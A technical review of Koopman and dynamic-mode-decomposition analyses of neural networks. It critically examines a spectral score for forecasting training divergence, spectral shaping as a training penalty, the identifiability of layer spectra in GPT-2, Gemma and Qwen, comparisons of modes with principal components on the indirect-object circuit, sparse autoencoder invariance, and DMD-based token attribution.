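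Such a layer also preserves disturbances. A disturbance keeps 62% of its size over 24 layers if every eigenvalue has modulus 0.98, but only 0.1% if every eigenvalue has modulus 0.75. Kim and colleagues argue that training continually adds noise, and that a network with little damping passes it through every layer, so a large learning rate is more likely to make training diverge.

The bound guarantees much less than this. With M = 0.80, a layer keeps at least 65% of the expected squared length, but over 24 layers the guarantee shrinks to 0.003%. Whitening also gives each layer its own units of length, so multiplying the factors of successive layers is not strictly valid. A network that preserves lengths does not diverge on its own, so the step from weak damping to divergence relies on an informal account of noise.

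Earlier theorists considered the same property a good sign. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work on dynamical isometry, which keeps the singular values of a network's Jacobian near 1 so that gradients neither vanish nor explode. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) likewise describes stable training as needing signals that neither vanish nor explode exponentially with depth. Those results concern singular values, which equal the moduli of the eigenvalues when a matrix is normal. The two views therefore conflict most directly when A is nearly normal, as Kim and colleagues assume. If A is far from normal, their argument is much weaker, because a perturbation can grow even when no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in modulus.

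They acknowledge one counterexample: Fixup and ReZero, initialization schemes that start each layer's own contribution at zero. Every layer is then initially the identity, so near-unit mass is close to 1, yet training is often stable. They therefore add the condition that the layers must change their input appreciably, and advise computing the score only after some training.

OLMo 3 7B may be another. Fernando and Guitchounts found that before training, its average Jacobian in every layer after the first is almost symmetric, with eigenvalues clustered tightly around 1. Its developers nevertheless trained it for 1.41 million steps. But a Jacobian is not a whitened DMD fit, so the network's near-unit mass could differ, and its layers might change their input too little to meet the extra condition. Training also made the early and middle layers much less normal, so near-normality at the start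 need not last.

### A score that mostly identifies one architecture

The main test used small GPT-2-style transformers on associative recall, a synthetic task in which the network reads a list of key–value pairs and must return the value paired with a given key. The networks differ in normalization, the operation that rescales a state to a standard size. Pre-LN normalizes the input to each attention or feedforward step, Post-LN normalizes after the step's output is added to the residual stream, and RMSNorm is a simpler form of normalization. DeepNorm and SubLN are variants intended to make deep networks more stable. The spectral radius in the table is the largest eigenvalue modulus.

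| Normalization | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Expansive share | Spectral radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 7.5% |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 7.48 | 1.4% |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.28 | 13.1% |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.94 | 20.0% |
| SubLN | 12 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.54 | 2.23 | 9.0% |
| None | 84 | 96.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.11 | 54.2% (3 runs) |

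Kim and colleagues measure the forecast by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-diverging run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Near-unit mass reaches 0.995, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.986 to 1.000. The best of their gradient-based baselines, a count of loss spikes over the first 500 training steps, reaches 0.758, and the size of the initial gradient 0.621.

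A label that records only whether the network has normalization would do almost as well. Of the 214 runs, 81 diverged, all without normalization. The other 133 consist of 130 runs with normalization and three without. The label ranks each diverging run above all 130 normalized runs and ties with the other three, so its AUROC is

(130 + 3 × ½) / 133 = 0.989.

That lies inside the confidence interval for near-unit mass, and nobody needs a forward pass to know whether a network has normalization layers.

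The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what the score adds. The score varies little within each type (0.02 or less). If it therefore ranks every unnormalized network above every normalized one, an overall AUROC of 0.995 requires an AUROC of about 0.78 among the unnormalized networks. That estimate depends on the three runs that survived, and an uninformative score would produce an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 about one time in ten.

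DeepNorm doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well. All of its eigenvalues are expansive, so its layers have no damping by this measure, yet none of its 12 runs diverged. It still gets the safest score, because eigenvalues above 1.05 don't count towards near-unit mass. Kim and colleagues say that DeepNorm's scaling keeps the states bounded. That is plausible, but it means the stability comes from the normalization and doesn't show in the layer's eigenvalues. Kim and colleagues also describe Pre-LN and RMSNorm as more contractive, although over half of the eigenvalues in each are expansive.

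The evidence for near-normality is also incomplete. The preprint's text gives networks without normalization an eigenvector condition number of 1.11, which would make them almost exactly normal. But the table and a later comparison of architectures both list 1.11 as their spectral radius, so the number was probably copied from the wrong column. The table has no condition numbers, so it doesn't show whether the theorem's main assumption holds for the networks that diverged.

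The preprint's AUROC of 0.845 for the spectral radius is also hard to reconcile with the table. The spectral radius is about 1.11 for all the unnormalized networks and above 2 for all the others, so ranking runs by it should give an AUROC above 0.97 or below 0.03, depending on whether high or low values count as risky. The table and the AUROC values may come from different sets of runs or from different ways of combining the layers. If so, the estimate of 0.78 would also change.

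Avoiding divergence did not guarantee that a network learned the task. With four pairs in each list, picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 25% of the time, and every normalized group averaged less than that. The three unnormalized runs that did not diverge did far better than any normalized group.

### What the score leaves out

Near-unit mass at initialization depends on the starting weights and the data, so two runs that differ only in learning rate have the same score. But the learning rate has a large effect on whether training diverges. Without normalization, fewer than 20% of runs diverged at a rate of 0.002, compared with 66.7% at rates between 0.005 and 0.01. The score might help identify networks that are generally fragile, but an engineer cannot use it to determine which of these rates is safe.

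Qiu and colleagues instead monitor the network during training by calculating how closely each input to a layer aligns with the leading singular vector of the layer's weight matrix. In a healthy layer, the alignment is positive for some inputs and negative for others. A shift to nearly all one sign is a warning sign of instability. They compared stable and unstable runs of the same architecture, so normalization did not differ between them. In a GPT-2 model whose loss exploded around step 11,000, they could distinguish the unstable run by about step 6,600, whereas growth in the weight norm became apparent only around step 8,000. This kind of monitoring can reflect the effect of the learning rate, but it gives a warning only after training has begun.

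The best within-family evidence that near-unit mass predicts divergence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of several alternative feedforward networks. Four configurations with near-unit masses of 0.45, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72 diverged in 1, 2, 4 and 6 of 24 runs, respectively. However, the spectral radius and the linear fit error rank the configurations in the same order, so the result doesn't favor near-unit mass over either of them.

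Absolute scores do not transfer well between tasks. Pre-LN transformers score 0.16 on associative recall and 0.42 on a synthetic language task. The preprint's abstract describes the score as a "probability of failure", but Kim and colleagues found that predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 28 percentage points. The August version calls it a risk score and adds a separate calibration step, fitted on held-out runs, for users who need probabilities.

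### Changing the spectrum during training

Koopman Spectral Shaping uses the same eigenvalues to alter training. Every 10 to 20 steps, it refits the DMD matrices for about half the layers and adds a penalty to the training loss. One part of the penalty discourages expansive eigenvalues, and the other moves the mass of eigenvalues near the unit circle towards a target.

Kim and colleagues tried this on networks without normalization, at learning rates between 0.005 and 0.01, with 24 runs per treatment. They compared it with gradient clipping, a standard precaution that caps the size of the gradient before each update, and with penalties unrelated to the spectrum that had the same computing overhead of about 11%.

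| Treatment | Diverged | Near-unit mass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.85 |
| Gradient clipping at 1.0 | 58.3% | 0.83 |
| Gradient clipping at 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.82 |
| Random penalty on layer outputs | 54.2% | 0.81 |
| Penalty on activation variance | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 45.8% | 0.78 |
| Spectral shaping, near-unit part only | 41.7% | 0.72 |
| Spectral shaping, expansive part only | 33.3% | 0.68 |
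| Spectral shaping, both parts | 12.5% | 0.58 |

This is stronger evidence than the forecast. Every network in the comparison lacks normalization and the learning rates cover the same range, so differences in architecture cannot explain the result. The comparison with penalties of matched overhead also makes it unlikely that just any extra constraint on the weights would have worked as well. Full spectral shaping left 3 of 24 runs diverging, compared with 12 for the better gradient clipping method. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. Accuracy also rose, from 28.5% without treatment to 48.2%.

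The ablation gives less support to near-unit mass in particular. With only the part of the penalty that targets near-unit mass, 10 runs diverged, one fewer than with the generic Jacobian penalty. With only the part that targets expansive eigenvalues, eight diverged, and near-unit mass fell further than with the part designed to lower it. Kim and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary, but the difference between eight divergences with one part and three with both would arise by chance about one time in six.

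They also report a correlation of −0.87 between the change in near-unit mass and the reduction in divergence, so larger falls in near-unit mass went with larger reductions. But the treatments change the weights in many ways, and both quantities could be responding to something else. A more specific test would hold the expansive eigenvalues fixed, raise or lower only the near-unit mass, and check whether divergence rises and falls with it.

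For most users, normalization is the simpler remedy. If a learning rate counts as stable when divergence is below 20%, spectral shaping raised the highest stable rate for unnormalized networks from 0.002 to 0.005. Pre-LN networks reached 0.005 without spectral shaping and 0.008 with it. Kim and colleagues advise against using it with Pre-LN or RMSNorm at conservative learning rates.

The penalty may still help with normalized language models. In Pre-LN models of three sizes, from 25 to 125 million parameters, it reduced diverging runs from 11 of 72 to 3 of 72 and lowered perplexity by 9% to 11%. These models would also be a much better test of the forecast than the associative-recall networks, because they all have the same normalization and only some of the runs diverged, but the preprint gives no AUROC for them.

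### How well a linear map fits trained language models

The eigenvalues are informative only if the fitted matrix describes what the layer does. Kim and colleagues check this with their ratio of fit error to change, which is about 1 for a prediction of no change. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, the ratio averages 0.45 in the first third of the layers, 0.58 in the middle third and 0.72 in the last. In squared terms, the linear map misses about 20% of the change in the early layers and 52% in the late ones. The ratio rises similarly in two GPT-2 models, from about 0.5 to 0.7.

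They call this pattern "Start Linear, End Nonlinear" and warn that the spectra of late layers are less reliable. This is compatible with the nearly symmetric late Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts found, because a late layer can make a relatively small change to the state that is still hard to fit with one matrix.

But the ratio may not measure nonlinearity alone. The language-model tests used 32 prompts of at most 64 tokens each, and only four or eight of the prompts were distinct. Repeated prompts produce the same states, so there were at most 512 distinct states, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B's residual stream. An unrestricted linear fit to so few states would generally have almost no error, whatever the layer computes. The reported errors must therefore depend on the truncation or on the regularization in the whitening step. If the changes made by late layers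 are spread over more directions, a low-rank fit would miss more of them even if the layers were perfectly linear. Fitting at several ranks on many more distinct texts, and measuring the error on other texts, would distinguish this effect from nonlinearity.

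## Koopman spectra of three language models and a known circuit

Kim and colleagues fitted their language-model spectra to at most a few hundred distinct states per layer, and the fitted model had no separate term for attention. Dhor and Chen (August 2026) give attention its own term and use between 100,000 and 400,000 transitions for their main measurements. They also have a different purpose. Interpretability researchers explain a language model by identifying the parts responsible for a behaviour, but they often find different parts when they use a second method or run the same one again. Dhor and Chen propose the spectrum, the set of Koopman eigenvalues, as a description that would stay the same.

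### Attention as an outside input

The state is the residual stream at one token position, and a time step is one layer. The layer adds the output of attention, u, and then the output of its feedforward network, m, which reads the sum:

next x = x + u + m(x + u).

Attention brings in information from other positions, so Dhor and Chen treat u as the input in DMD with control. They choose N observables, write Ψ(x) for the list of their values, and fit

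Ψ(next x) = AΨ(x) + Bu

by least squares, separately at each layer. The spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of A.

Their dictionary combines the leading principal directions of the states with random Fourier features (cosines of random projections). Most fits use 32 whitened observables. They also reduce u to its 64 leading principal directions. Using all 4,096 directions of the largest model would have left only about 1.5 samples per fitted number, and the fit would have reproduced the data regardless of what the layer did. The text comes from Wikipedia, and the models are GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base.

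The term Bu is an approximation because the feedforward network acts on x and u together. This causes the same difficulty as the product x₁u in the two-variable example.

### The identifiability theorem

A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix approach the true ones at the rate M^(−1/2), where M is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. Only the order of the eigenvalues remains undetermined, since they carry no labels. The theorem assumes that

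- the span of the dictionary is invariant for every value of u
- the observables are linearly independent, and u varies in all its directions
- the observables are uncorrelated with u
- extreme values of either are rare
- A has a full set of eigenvectors, and no two eigenvalues are closer than some gap Δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every eigenvalue is then accurate to within

C · κ(1 + ‖A‖)/η · √((N + log(1/δ))/M).

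Here κ is the condition number of the eigenvectors, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. η is small when some observables nearly duplicate others, and C stands for the remaining constants.

The proof has three steps. Averages of products of observables approach their true values at the rate M^(−1/2). The fitted matrix depends smoothly on those averages, so it converges at the same rate. The Bauer–Fike theorem then shows that an eigenvalue can move by at most κ times the error in the matrix. A separate argument shows that no estimator can converge faster than M^(−1/2).

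The original theorem depends on the gap Δ. The closest eigenvalues in these fits are only a few thousandths apart, so the theorem would require at least 6.4 × 10¹⁶ samples to apply to GPT-2 small. Dhor and Chen remove the gap requirement for the eigenvalues by pairing the two sets to minimize the largest discrepancy. This version applies from about 10⁷ samples, but its bound has an extra factor of 2N − 1. The bounds on the eigenvectors, and so on the modes, still depend on the gap.

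The estimate converges at the same rate whether or not the dictionary is invariant. Any dictionary has a best-fitting matrix for a given distribution of text, and the same three steps show that the estimate converges to that matrix. If the dictionary is invariant, the limit contains true eigenvalues of the Koopman operator (averaged over u). Otherwise it also contains an error that more data cannot remove, so convergence alone is not evidence that the dictionary was well chosen.

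### How fast the eigenvalues converge

Nobody knows the true spectrum of a trained model, so Dhor and Chen split the texts in half, fitted each half and measured the distance between the two spectra. They repeated this for increasing M. A distance proportional to M^−0.5 would match the theorem.

| Model | Layers | Width | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent with random directions |
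|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4,096 | −0.506 | 3.9 times | −0.406 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | −0.329 | 8.2 times | −0.240 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | −0.286 | 11 times | −0.290 |

The spectra converge in all three models, but only Qwen reaches the predicted rate, and only for the largest eigenvalue discrepancy, which is the one the theorem bounds. The median discrepancy has an exponent of −0.338 and the mean −0.375, so most of Qwen's spectrum converges about as slowly as the spectra of the smaller models. A dictionary of random directions also converges (last column), although there is no reason to expect it to be invariant.

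Dhor and Chen investigated why the smaller models fall short. Neither taking fewer tokens from each document nor using an estimator designed for data with extreme values made a difference. They attributed the shortfall to sample size relative to the theorem's threshold, because exponents tend to be steeper where that ratio is higher. But the correlation is only −0.28 and comes from 300 overlapping windows in 30 series. Qwen also reached the predicted rate with 23% of the threshold sample size, while GPT-2's random dictionary failed to reach it with three times the threshold.

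Nearly equal eigenvalues could also slow convergence. The matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. If an error ε replaces the zero, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± √ε. A matrix error that shrinks as M^(−1/2) then produces an eigenvalue error that shrinks only as M^(−1/4). The exponents for the two smaller models are close to −0.25. Close spacing would also fit GPT-2's exponents of −0.504 with eight observables and −0.239 with 128, since a larger set of eigenvalues is more crowded. It does not explain Qwen's largest discrepancy, because Qwen's closest eigenvalues are about as close together as GPT-2's.

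### Three modelling choices

Dhor and Chen compared the separate fits with a single matrix for all layers, measuring the relative error of each on transitions held out from the fit.

| Model | One matrix per layer | One matrix for all layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 | 19% |

The reported increases in error from pooling are 39%, 22% and 16% of the pooled error. These language models therefore do not apply one linear map throughout their depth. That weakens the case for fitting a single map to a vision transformer, although nobody has run this comparison on DINOv2.

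The result also limits a formula in the same paper. If a change d enters the state at one layer, the formula gives its effect k layers later as Aᵏd, which splits into the modes of A. But the layers have different matrices, so the effect would be a product of k matrices applied to d, and different matrices generally have different modes. The change would also alter what attention does in later layers. Dhor and Chen say they have not tested the formula on a real transformer.

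The attention input u is not really external, because attention reads the residual stream that it writes to. The most predictable combination of u's entries has a correlation of 0.82 with the observables in GPT-2 and above 0.9 in the other two models, so the theorem's assumption of zero correlation fails. However, the observables explain only 8% to 22% of u's variance.

As an alternative, Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part of u before fitting. The spectrum moved by 5.2 to 9.1 times the sampling floor, the distance between two halves of the data. They leave open which version is right. A little algebra helps to explain the difference. Split u into a predictable part GΨ(x) and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with the observables. Then

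AΨ(x) + Bu = (A + BG)Ψ(x) + Br.

Because r is uncorrelated with Ψ(x), the new fit returns A + BG, the same matrix as ordinary EDMD without the control input u. This matrix describes how the state changes on average when attention responds as it usually does, while A describes the change with attention's contribution held fixed. Both are reasonable to estimate, but they have different eigenvalues. *InputDSA* (2025) raises the related problem that external inputs can confound comparisons between systems when activity comes partly from those inputs and partly from internal dynamics.

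The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2. Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the norm to the dictionary and looked for an eigenvalue that matched the growth per layer. The largest eigenvalues were 1.137 in GPT-2, 1.107 in Gemma and 1.291 in Qwen, compared with measured growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. They count this as a prediction that could have failed.

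The match is less close than it looks, because any slow growth gives a factor near 1. As growth per layer, the GPT-2 figures are 13.7% and 11.1%, and the Gemma figures are 10.7% and 7.7%. The explanation is also doubtful. If the length grows by a factor g at every layer, the length is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue g. Its logarithm increases by the constant log g at each layer, so the logarithm and a constant function together have only the eigenvalue 1. An eigenvalue near g more likely comes from the principal directions, which were already in the dictionary and also grow when the whole vector does. The largest eigenvalue of a fit without the logarithm would settle this, but Dhor and Chen do not report it.

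### Why modes and principal components differ

Dhor and Chen prove that the modes and the principal directions cannot all coincide when A is non-normal. Principal directions are orthogonal, so if all of them were eigenvectors of A, then A would have a full orthogonal set of eigenvectors and would therefore be normal.

To find out how far apart the two sets can be, they use a family of matrices with rows (λ₁, c) and (0, λ₂), and add independent noise of variance 1 to both variables at every step. Take λ₁ = 0.9, λ₂ = 0.5 and c = 5, the matrix that produced false growth under truncation. Its modes are (1, 0) and (5, −0.4), which are only 4.6° apart. In the long run the covariance matrix Σ of the states satisfies

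Σ = AΣAᵀ + I,

which gives a variance of about 468 for the first variable, 1.33 for the second, and a covariance of 6.06. Nearly all the variance lies along the first variable, because the large entry c keeps feeding the second into it. The leading principal direction is 0.7° from the first axis, and the other must be at a right angle to it. That puts the second principal direction 85° from the nearer mode. As c grows, both modes close in on the first axis and the angle approaches 90°. It reaches 89.7° when the condition number is about 500.

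In this example, though, the leading principal direction almost coincides with a mode. Non-normality leaves no mode near the low-variance direction, but it gives no reason to expect a few leading principal components to work better than a few modes. Dhor and Chen stress that the theorem predicts that the two sets differ, not which set is better. Principal directions and modes can also differ when A is normal. If two variables decay independently at different rates but receive the same noise, they are correlated, and the principal directions lie between the modes.

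The trained models are clearly non-normal in the whitened coordinates of the fit, but the degree is uncertain. For layer 18 of Qwen with 32 observables, the paper gives a condition number of 494.7 in one place and 53.2 in another. The theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue of A lies inside the unit circle, since otherwise the long-run covariance does not exist. The fits that included the length of the residual stream violate this assumption because they had eigenvalues above 1.

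### Testing the modes on a known circuit

Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the heads of GPT-2 small finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

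The usual measure of success is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Dhor and Chen measured an average difference of 3.23 on 4,096 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 25 to 1 in favor of the right name. If the modes described the mechanism, a few of them should correspond to the circuit, and removing those few should reduce the logit difference.

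Modes belong to the space of observables, so Dhor and Chen first fitted a linear map from that space back to the residual stream. The map's median error on new states is 23%. They then added modes one by one, aiming for an overlap of 0.8 with the directions in which each class of heads writes. For the name movers, 96 of the 128 modes reached only 0.26, and the other classes they report did little better. 96 random directions would give an expected overlap of 0.125, because they span an eighth of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

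For the ablation test, they removed a few directions from the state at layer 9 and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

| Directions removed | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | 60% | 67% |
| Modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | below 7% | below 7% |

Removing eight principal directions lowers the odds from 25:1 to less than 4:1, while removing eight modes lowers them only to about 11:1. PCA is thus the better tool for this behaviour, and it needs no model of the dynamics.

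Both comparisons in the table are confounded. Dhor and Chen picked the modes that contributed most to the answer but did not pick the random directions that way, so selection alone could explain part of the modes' lead. The principal directions carry the most variance, so removing them disturbs the state most, and a large enough disturbance can spoil an answer without damaging the mechanism that produces it. Removing equal amounts of variance in each case would separate the effect of the disturbance's size from the effect of damaging the mechanism.

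The percentages may also understate how much the removed directions mattered. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name when the usual name movers are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal removes this opposition rather than switching the components on. In the same GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way. Such compensation could hide some of the damage from either kind of ablation, though not necessarily the same share of each.

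### Stable eigenvalues, unstable modes

The selected modes can change between data samples even when the spectrum is stable. Dhor and Chen chose the 16 modes that contributed most to the indirect-object answer, repeated the selection with a new sample of data, and compared the subspaces that the two sets spanned. The median agreement was 0.290 on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. A researcher who called those modes "the circuit" would therefore have reported largely different directions with another sample.

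The theorem does not guarantee agreement here, because its bound for eigenvectors requires about 10¹⁶ samples. Choosing the top 16 modes also adds a cutoff, and small errors can move modes across it. But agreement could also be low because different sets of modes serve the same function. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested several standard criteria for explanations of small networks and found that more than one explanation satisfied them at every stage of the analysis. One could test whether this is true of modes by measuring the effect of those chosen from one sample on prompts from another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses a comparable test on neurons in pretrained language models, trying every subset of a group to see whether separate parts of it can each serve the same function.

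### Prediction across layers

Principal components summarize the state at one layer, while modes are supposed to describe what passes between layers. PCA should therefore lose its advantage when predicting states further from the layer where the directions were computed. Dhor and Chen tested this in GPT-2 by using a state's components along 8 to 64 directions at one layer to predict the state k layers later. They scaled the error so that the best possible choice of directions scores 0 and random directions score 1.

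PCA's lead over the modes shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead. It shrank steadily from every starting layer, so the trend does not come from mixing different layers. This supports the idea that high-variance directions matter less for predicting distant layers.

The modes did not overtake PCA at any distance, however. The best directions, which define the zero of the scale, come from a rank-limited linear regression. This regression needs neither eigenvalues nor a lifted state, and by construction neither PCA nor the modes can beat it on the data used to fit it. It is the obvious tool for predicting a later layer from a few numbers. Dhor and Chen also tried extending the removal to every later layer, to stop the directions carrying information forward. At layer 9 PCA still removed more of the logit difference than the modes did, and at earlier layers the whole effect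 vanished whichever directions they removed.

### Sparse autoencoders as dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The directions are called features, and researchers hope that each has a meaning a person can recognize. The encoder produces a vector z with one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder D adds the features up again. A common training loss is

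‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values of z, penalizes the use of many features. The TopK design drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries.

The features vary a good deal between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in random seed shared 30% of their features.

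Dhor and Chen attribute this variability to a missing condition. Their theorem assumes that the span of the entries of z is invariant from one layer to the next, but the loss concerns one layer in isolation, so nothing encourages that invariance. Their conclusion does not follow, because invariance is a sufficient condition in the theorem and they never show that it is necessary. Other theorems need no condition on the next layer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique when the true features are extremely sparse. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which two runs nearly agree, such as accurate reconstruction and features that are distinct enough when they occur together. Both papers appeared before Dhor and Chen described their own theorem as, to their knowledge, the first of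 its kind for a building block of interpretability.

Dhor and Chen separately measured whether the autoencoders are far from invariant. They used 32 entries of z as the observables and compared them with their own dictionary and with random directions. The residual is the part of the next layer's observables that the linear model misses, as a fraction of their total size.

| Model | Own dictionary | Random directions | Sparse autoencoder |
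|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

The autoencoders' far worse results in the table depend on which 32 features are used. The public autoencoders have between 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the table uses those that are active most often. When Dhor and Chen instead chose the features whose activity varied most, the autoencoder's residual was 0.70 times that of their own dictionary, and the order reversed in every case. They had set a criterion in advance that the order in the table should hold clearly in 80% of their comparisons, but it held in 49%. The test used at most one in 500 of an autoencoder's features, so it is weak evidence about the span of the whole autoencoder.

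Whitening also affects the residuals. Before whitening, GPT-2's autoencoder had a residual of 0.287, slightly lower than those of the other two dictionaries, because most of its entries are usually zero and therefore easy to predict. Dhor and Chen caught this problem, but they do not report how well predicting no change would do, so some of the low residuals may be due more to the similarity of successive states than to invariance.

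### Training for invariance

A better test of the explanation is to impose invariance and see what improves. Dhor and Chen trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 and added a penalty on the part of the next layer's features that a linear model fails to predict. They kept the number of active features fixed at 32.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance residual | 0.438 | 0.333 |
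| Distance between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Share of variance not reconstructed | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Share of features ever active | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of features across seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The spectrum became 41% more reproducible, but reconstruction got somewhat worse. The features became less consistent across seeds, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. At a penalty weight of 10, the autoencoder collapsed, with only 4% of its features still in use.

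It is also unclear whether invariance made the spectrum more stable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the experiment with a ReLU autoencoder, the distance between spectra fell by 22% even though the residual rose from 0.413 to 0.435. The penalty might work by leaving fewer features active or by making the fit better conditioned. Either would reduce sampling error, the only kind of error that comparing two halves of the data can detect.

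Feature agreement and spectral agreement can move in opposite directions because the spectrum depends only on the span of the observables. Two dictionaries with no feature in common have the same spectrum if each one's observables are linear combinations of the other's. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something similar without modeling dynamics, by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Features that rarely reappeared from one run to the next still occupied much the same subspace, so the runs differed mainly in how they divided that subspace into features.

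### What makes a spectrum a property of the model

Dhor and Chen call the spectrum "a coordinate-free property of the model". It is coordinate-free, because replacing the observables with independent linear combinations of themselves leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, as whitening does. Adding an observable, or replacing one with a function outside the span, can change the eigenvalues. Their formal statement is therefore narrower than the quoted description and describes an invariant of the layer's map together with the dictionary.

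If the span were exactly invariant, the choice of dictionary functions would matter less, since every fitted eigenvalue would belong to the Koopman operator and a larger invariant dictionary would only add more eigenvalues. With residuals between 0.15 and 0.30, the fitted eigenvalues are approximations that depend on the chosen functions. They also depend on the text, because least squares gives more weight to common states, and on whether attention is treated as an input. Like regression coefficients, they can be perfectly reproducible and still change when one adds another variable.

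Dhor and Chen's comparison of different models shows this effect. They proposed treating two models as distinct if their spectra differ by more than the sampling floor, and included three copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds as a control. At all three depths, every pair of models was distinct by this test, including every pair of copies. Even the closest copies differed by 4.64 times the floor. Dhor and Chen attributed this to the dictionaries, which they fitted separately to each model. These dictionaries are only approximately invariant, so the spectra contain errors that more data would not remove. The copies also have different weights, so their true spectra could differ too.

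The distances still carry some information. A randomly chosen pair of copies was closer than a randomly chosen pair from different model families 84% of the time on one measure of distance, and 97% of the time halfway through the networks. Dhor and Chen therefore recommend using the distances between copies with different seeds as a baseline, which matters for any comparison of training runs by their spectra. The effect of the dictionary needs a separate control, such as fitting the same layer with several unrelated dictionaries and keeping only the eigenvalues that recur in all of them with small residuals on new text. Dhor and Chen compare halves of the data within one dictionary, but do not report how closely the eigenvalues from different dictionaries agree.

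## Ranking input tokens by their projection on dynamic modes

Dhor and Chen followed hidden states through the layers and found that principal directions located a known behaviour better than modes did. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, follow hidden states along the tokens of a text and report that modes do better. Their input attribution method, DMDIntel, scores each input token by how much it contributed to the model's answer. The models are classifiers, such as one that labels a product review "positive" or "negative".

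### From hidden states to a ranked list

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model to answer with a class label.
2. Choose one layer in the upper half of the model.
3. Run the text through the model once and record the output of that layer's feedforward network at every token.
4. Subtract from each of these vectors the one that the prompt gives without any text.
5. Run DMD on the resulting sequence, or on delay coordinates built from it.
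6. Keep the five modes with the largest amplitudes.
7. Score each token and rank the tokens by score.

With hₜ for the vector at token t and φ₁ to φ₅ for the modes, the score is

sₜ = Σᵢ |⟨hₜ − hₜ₋₁, φᵢ⟩| / ‖φᵢ‖.

A token therefore scores highly if the feedforward output changes a lot from the previous token to this one, in directions that the five modes cover.

To choose the layer, Joshi and colleagues compare the tokens' vectors with the prompt's. The two are nearly orthogonal around the middle of the model and become more similar towards the end. Among the layers where the average cosine similarity is below 0.25, they take the one just before the steepest rise. Moving one layer up or down changes the results by at most two percentage points.

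The subtraction in step 4 cancels out of hₜ − hₜ₋₁, so it affects only the modes. It probably helps because one of the modes would otherwise represent the part that all the vectors share. Without the subtraction, the share of important words that the method finds drops by 2 to 4 percentage points in reviews and by at most one point in the other datasets.

The amplitude in step 6 has two versions. The starting amplitude measures how much of a mode goes into the first token's vector. The other version averages the amplitude over the whole text, so it favours modes that decay slowly. Over 60 tokens, a mode whose eigenvalue has modulus 0.95 averages 32% of its starting amplitude, while one with modulus 0.7 averages only 6%. The eigenvalues affect the score only through this average.

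The formula also does not use the model's answer. Fine-tuning shapes the hidden states, but the ranking would be the same whether one asked why the model leaned towards "negative" or why it did not lean further. Gradient methods such as the Jacobian Scopes of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) instead measure each token's influence on a particular output.

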